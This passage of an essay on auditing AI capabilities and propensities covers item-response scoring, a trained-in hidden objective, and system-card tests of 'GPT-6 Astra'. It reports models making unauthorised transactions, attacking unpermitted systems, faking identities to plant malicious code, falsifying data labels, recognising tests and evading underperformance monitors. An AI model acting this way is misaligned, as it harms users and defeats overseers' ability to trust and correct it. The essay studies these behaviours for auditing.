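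The method starts without knowing any of this. It takes one capability and one condition at a time, such as picking up items and having an empty arm, and tests whether the condition must be true, must be false, or doesn't matter. It designs an instruction for which two of these possibilities predict different results, has the robot carry it out in a simulator, and rejects the possibility whose prediction was wrong. It learns the effects of each capability in the same way, and later estimates their probabilities from the recorded attempts.

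With three capabilities and five conditions, there are 30 such questions, 15 about preconditions and 15 about effects. Each question has three possible answers, so there are 3³⁰ possible models, or about 200 trillion. Comparing the answers in pairs, one question at a time, takes at most 90 comparisons.

Learning from experiments has two advantages over learning rules from logs. The experimenter can create situations that haven't come up before, and the resulting model can represent capabilities that use something up. After the robot picks up a can, its arm is no longer empty, so it can't also pick up a plate. In Spera's framework, the robot could end up holding both.

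However, the experimenter has to supply the names of the robot's capabilities and the conditions that might matter. If the experimenter leaves out whether a door is open, the method can't reveal that the robot is able to prop it open with a chair. Verma and colleagues also assume that the experimenter can observe everything relevant and that only the robot's actions change anything. Neither assumption holds for a language model with internet access.

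For such models, even deciding what to test is difficult. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) uses one model to propose a large set of capabilities on which to test another. A statistical method predicts the tested model's score on each capability from its scores on similar ones, then helps select the most informative test to run next. This should find more than a fixed set of tests would. But the method assumes that scores vary smoothly between similar capabilities, and a model might be surprisingly good at one dangerous task while failing at others like it. The candidate capabilities also come from a finite list.

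### Capability thresholds and the end of proof by inability

Developers of the most advanced models use capability thresholds to decide what precautions to take. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set thresholds called High and Critical for several kinds of dangerous capability, including cyberattacks. A model that reached High would need adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached Critical would also need them during development.

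A threshold, like a forbidden set, depends on what a model can do and not on what its goals are. But developers test models against thresholds instead of deriving the answer from rules. Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A closure, by contrast, can show that an outcome is out of reach, but only if the lists used to derive it are complete.

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, discusses how developers could justify releasing a model. One way is to argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. Others include arguing that control measures would stop it, or that it would not try even if it could.

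An inability argument is most convincing for a system with a few fixed tools. Suppose the payment assistant can act only through a bank's software, which rejects every payee outside a list the assistant can't edit. The auditor can then be fairly confident that the rules cover everything the assistant can do on its own. The auditor also has to consider everyone the assistant works with, including any manager it might persuade to change the list. The argument holds if the assistant still couldn't pay a stranger with their help.

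This argument is much harder to make for an assistant that can write and run code. It also fails if the system needs a dangerous ability for its work, such as the ability to find security flaws.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had Critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level. Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

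Limiting who can use a version of a model can restore part of the inability argument, because everyone else is unable to use that version. But training a model to refuse, unlike removing a tool, may leave the ability in place, so an auditor needs evidence that the model will keep refusing when someone tries hard to make it comply.

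## Auditing what a system tends to do

If a system can do harm and its owner can't remove that ability, an auditor needs to know what the system will do with it. A capability audit can't determine this. For example, it can't distinguish the payment assistant's two copies. Both fail because they can pay a stranger, and both would pass if the firm removed the tool for editing the payee list.

To find out which copy it has bought, the firm could stage a hundred mornings on which a supplier's invoice arrives at 9:00 and a stranger emails at 9:05. If the assistant pays the stranger on 97 of them, the firm has measured a propensity. It can predict what the assistant will do on similar mornings, but it doesn't know why.

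An auditor could use a goal to explain the 97 payments and to predict behaviour on a morning unlike any of the hundred, such as one when the bank rejects new payees. An auditor who has measured only the propensity needs to measure it again whenever the circumstances change.

### The ideal band

The standard way to measure a capability comes from educational testing. It gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and says that the probability of a correct answer is

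P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The slope a controls how sharply success depends on ability. A test taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding, and more ability always raises that chance.

Unlike a capability, a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payouts are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best for an agent that wants the highest average payout. A very cautious agent takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance.

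They therefore give each question a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and multiply two curves together:

P = A · σ(a′(θ − b_l)) · σ(a′(b_u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency. The first curve falls when the agent has too little of it, and the second falls when it has too much. Setting a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band, makes the curves steeper for narrow bands. Setting A = 1/σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band and close to one half at its limits.

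In the example, the limits for risk aversion are −3 and 1. With a = 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Risk aversion (θ) | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|
| −3 (reckless) | 54% |
| −1 | 100% |
| 0 (no bias) | 90% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 3 (very cautious) | 4% |

Oddly, a slightly reckless agent does better than an unbiased one. The formula always puts the peak in the middle of the band, even when the band extends further in one direction than the other. A steeper slope would reduce the difference.

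The capability model is the special case in which a system can't have too much of a trait, such as skill at arithmetic. The upper limit then goes to infinity, the second curve becomes 1 everywhere, a′ shrinks back to a and A becomes 1. This leaves σ(a(θ − b_l)), the standard model with b_l as the difficulty. Mathematically, a capability is therefore a kind of propensity, although the two words mean quite different things to an auditor.

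### How much tendencies add to prediction

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one doesn't know about. They wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each propensity and had GPT-4.1 judge the band for every question. They then gave 12 language models instructions ranging from extreme bias in one direction to extreme bias in the other, and found the value of θ that best fitted each model's right and wrong answers.

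Most of the models followed the instructions closely. For most combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the bias the researchers asked for and the bias they measured was at least 0.9. One exception was Nemo, whose measured introversion hardly responded to the instructions (a correlation of 0.12). Without any instructions, Llama 3.2 was strongly inclined to take risks, scoring −2.79 on a scale where most of the other models were within about one point of zero.

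Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested whether this helps to predict performance on other tasks. They used 360 questions, each with a passage, and half the passages did not contain the answer. An overconfident model will invent answers when the passage lacks them, while a timid one may withhold answers it could have given. For each model and level of bias, the researchers trained a program to predict which questions the model would get right. One version received only ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 abilities. Others also received the question's band for ultracrepidarianism, or for all four propensities.

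They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen success as more likely than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5. Adding propensities usually raised the score by 0.02 or 0.03. When OpenAI's o1 was instructed to be overconfident, adding ultracrepidarianism alone raised the score from 0.673 to 0.720. For GPT-4o with neutral instructions, the score fell from 0.654 to 0.642.

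The researchers repeated the comparison on six existing tests, including law school and civil service entrance exams, none of which were designed with propensities in mind. When the program had to predict results on a test it had not trained on, propensities raised the average score by 0.019, and 10 of 12 models improved (p = 0.0068). When it had trained on other questions from the same tests, the gain was 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from zero.

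These gains are small, but exams such as law school admission tests are a poor place to look for large ones, because few of their questions elicit any tendency other than trying to answer correctly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more when models act over long periods or interact with people, though they did not test this.

### A battery of 28 propensities

Four scales are too few for an audit. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, from October 2026, extends the method to 28, mostly taken from research on people. They fall into five groups:

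- survival, such as preferring rewards now to rewards later
- needs, such as the need for power
- personality, which covers the five traits psychologists most often use
- influence, such as altruism, competitiveness and Machiavellianism
- values, such as security and tradition

In one example for cooperativeness, a programmer can use the team's existing login module or build one alone. Building one delays the project and brings a formal warning. Even someone who mildly dislikes teamwork will score lower on this example. An agent would need a stronger aversion to refuse help when its own server was about to be destroyed.

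GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions from the researchers' instructions. Each question was meant to separate two neighbouring levels on a seven-point scale, and was stored with the range of levels at which an agent should answer correctly. GPT-5.1 then estimated the range for each question without access to the stored one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of questions, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%. Exact agreement varied from 62.1% for cooperativeness to 6.2% for psychopathy.

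Agreement was lowest, at less than 9%, on the questions meant to catch a mild bias. GPT-5.1 tended to predict that a mildly biased agent would still answer them correctly. This could be a serious weakness in an audit, because a developer is more likely to overlook a mild bias than an extreme one.

The comparison tests only whether two language models read the same rubric similarly. The researchers acknowledge that there is no independent truth about the right ranges, and they did not use the battery to measure any AI system. They also don't know whether distinctions from human psychology, such as the one between needing power and valuing it, apply to machines. An auditor could use the battery to profile a model, but would still have to find out what, if anything, explains the profile.

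### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then tested whether four teams of auditors could find it without knowing what to look for.

The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 such flaws. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit many of the flaws and to avoid revealing what it was doing. Afterwards, the model also exploited flaws it had encountered only in the documents.

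That last result is why it makes sense to speak of an objective here. Adding chocolate to recipes is an odd propensity, and a model's odd propensities might have nothing in common. In this case, the objective of pleasing reward models explains all of them and predicts others that training never rewarded.

Three of the teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, trying to provoke revealing answers and looking for interpretable features in the model's activity. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. With four teams and one model, this is weak evidence about how often audits succeed. The teams also knew they were playing an auditing game, and the training data that three of them could search contained the documents that taught the model about the flaws.

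AuditBench, a 2026 successor by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, expands the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. The models' answers to direct questions don't reveal these behaviours. An AI agent, rather than a human team, investigates each model with various sets of tools.

The agent did best with tools for questioning the model from outside, especially ones that use other language models to generate many different prompts. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but several that worked well by themselves did not make the agent more successful. In the earlier experiment, the only team that failed was the one without access to the model's internals. The two results seem to conflict, but the successful teams also had the training data, and people may make better use of internal evidence than an AI agent does.

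Sheshadri and colleagues also found that behaviours were easier to uncover if the model had learned them from invented documents than from demonstrations. Marks and colleagues had relied partly on documents, so their teams may have had a relatively easy task. In both experiments the researchers had planted the behaviour deliberately, so they could check the auditors' answers. If an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary commercial model, nobody has a known answer to check that result against.

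### Tests of a model on the market

Developers also test the tendencies of models they intend to sell. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the tests resemble the payment assistant's situation. OpenAI gave the models tasks in email, sales and other office software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. In some runs, the models had a confirmation policy that specified when to stop and ask the user, for example before buying something.

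| Share of runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions, no confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Any harmful outcome, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any harmful outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The policy is an instruction that removes none of Sol's tools, so Sol can still make the same transactions. Yet its rate of unauthorised transactions fell by four-fifths. Astra did better than Sol even without the policy, although Astra is the more capable model. An auditor who looked only at capabilities would have ranked the two models in the opposite order.

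But a tendency measured in one setting may not carry over to another. In a second test, OpenAI gave the models some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, where success means obtaining a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI also planted a second flag in nearby systems that the models had no permission to attack. Sol made a serious attempt to attack those systems in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

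The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra acted maliciously outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. In some cases it invented identities and made useful contributions to somebody's software project, so that the owners would trust it and accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra acted maliciously outside the challenge in two of 500 runs.

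According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, AISI also found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out these simulated attacks, whereas Sol looks worse in OpenAI's test. Both results may be right, since each describes behaviour in a particular kind of situation, but a simple goal that fits both is hard to find. If Astra wanted to solve its assigned challenge by any means, we would expect it to attack the planted flag as well as the software projects.

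Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, produced a result that looks a little more like evidence of a goal. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt stated that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. At the original rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels, but none did.

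If Astra had been falsifying labels to protect other models, it would have had a reason to stop once it learned that false labels would hurt them. That would be the kind of adjustment psychologists look for in rats. But any warning that accuracy mattered might also have made it stop. To distinguish the two explanations, Apollo could tell Astra that false labels would harm something unrelated, such as the laboratory's budget. If Astra went back to falsifying labels, it would be more plausible that concern for other models had made it stop.

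### Models that recognise the test

OpenAI reports that Apollo concludes almost nothing from the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra. Apollo had only three days, and Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest setting. A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested.

OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for a model acting on its reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored, in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. Suppose the payment assistant that pays whoever emailed last can tell that the stranger on a staged morning is invented. It could then pay the supplier on all 100 mornings, and the firm would wrongly conclude that it had bought the other copy.

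One remedy is to build the test from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding models, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending. Another model simulated the tools. A monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's.

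Astra still mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that recognising tests explains the improvement, but leaving out those tasks only removes suspicions that the models wrote down.

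A model's silence about being tested is also becoming harder to interpret. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over what appears in its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When instructed to underperform in a test without getting caught, Astra could evade monitors designed to detect deliberate underperformance. It can also do more without writing any reasoning. These results mostly show what Astra can do when asked to hide something. They don't show that it tends to hide things unprompted, but they make such a tendency harder to rule out.

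Tests can miss rare behaviour even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. Astra's 34 flags amount to about one in 1,600 tasks. If the payment assistant misdirected money at that rate, a firm that watched 100 staged mornings would have a 94% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even if all 100 went well, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. An assistant that makes 10,000 payments a day would misdirect about six of them at Astra's rate and 300 at a rate of 3%.

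### Rules and release decisions

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, allows for both kinds of audit. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, lists "model capabilities" and "model propensities" under separate headings as sources of systemic risk. The capabilities include offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to deceive, and harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals. A third heading covers a model's access to tools and other features of its surroundings.

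The Code lists making things up alongside pursuing goals and seeking power, though these are quite different kinds of tendency. An auditor can measure how often a model makes things up by counting its false statements, but counting is not enough to establish that a model pursues a goal.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of how the model tended to behave. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

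Mint adds that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. Persistence is a tendency with an ideal band. A payment assistant with too little of it leaves invoices unpaid when the bank's website is slow, while one with too much may try somebody else's login after a payment is rejected.

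The press reports give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell what threshold OpenAI had set or how far the model fell short of it. But its capabilities alone can't explain the decision, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's next release supports this reading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the new model is also rated Critical for cybersecurity, and is the first OpenAI has released publicly with a High rating for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI therefore held back one model because of its behaviour, then released another that had crossed an additional capability threshold. The thresholds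 still mattered, since InfoCity says OpenAI responded to the ratings by adding monitoring and tightening filters.

A firm that runs its payment assistant on these models would need to repeat its staged mornings after every update, because the old count of payments to strangers came from a model the firm no longer uses. The old closure is still correct if the tools and permissions stay the same and the new model can't do anything with them that the old one couldn't.
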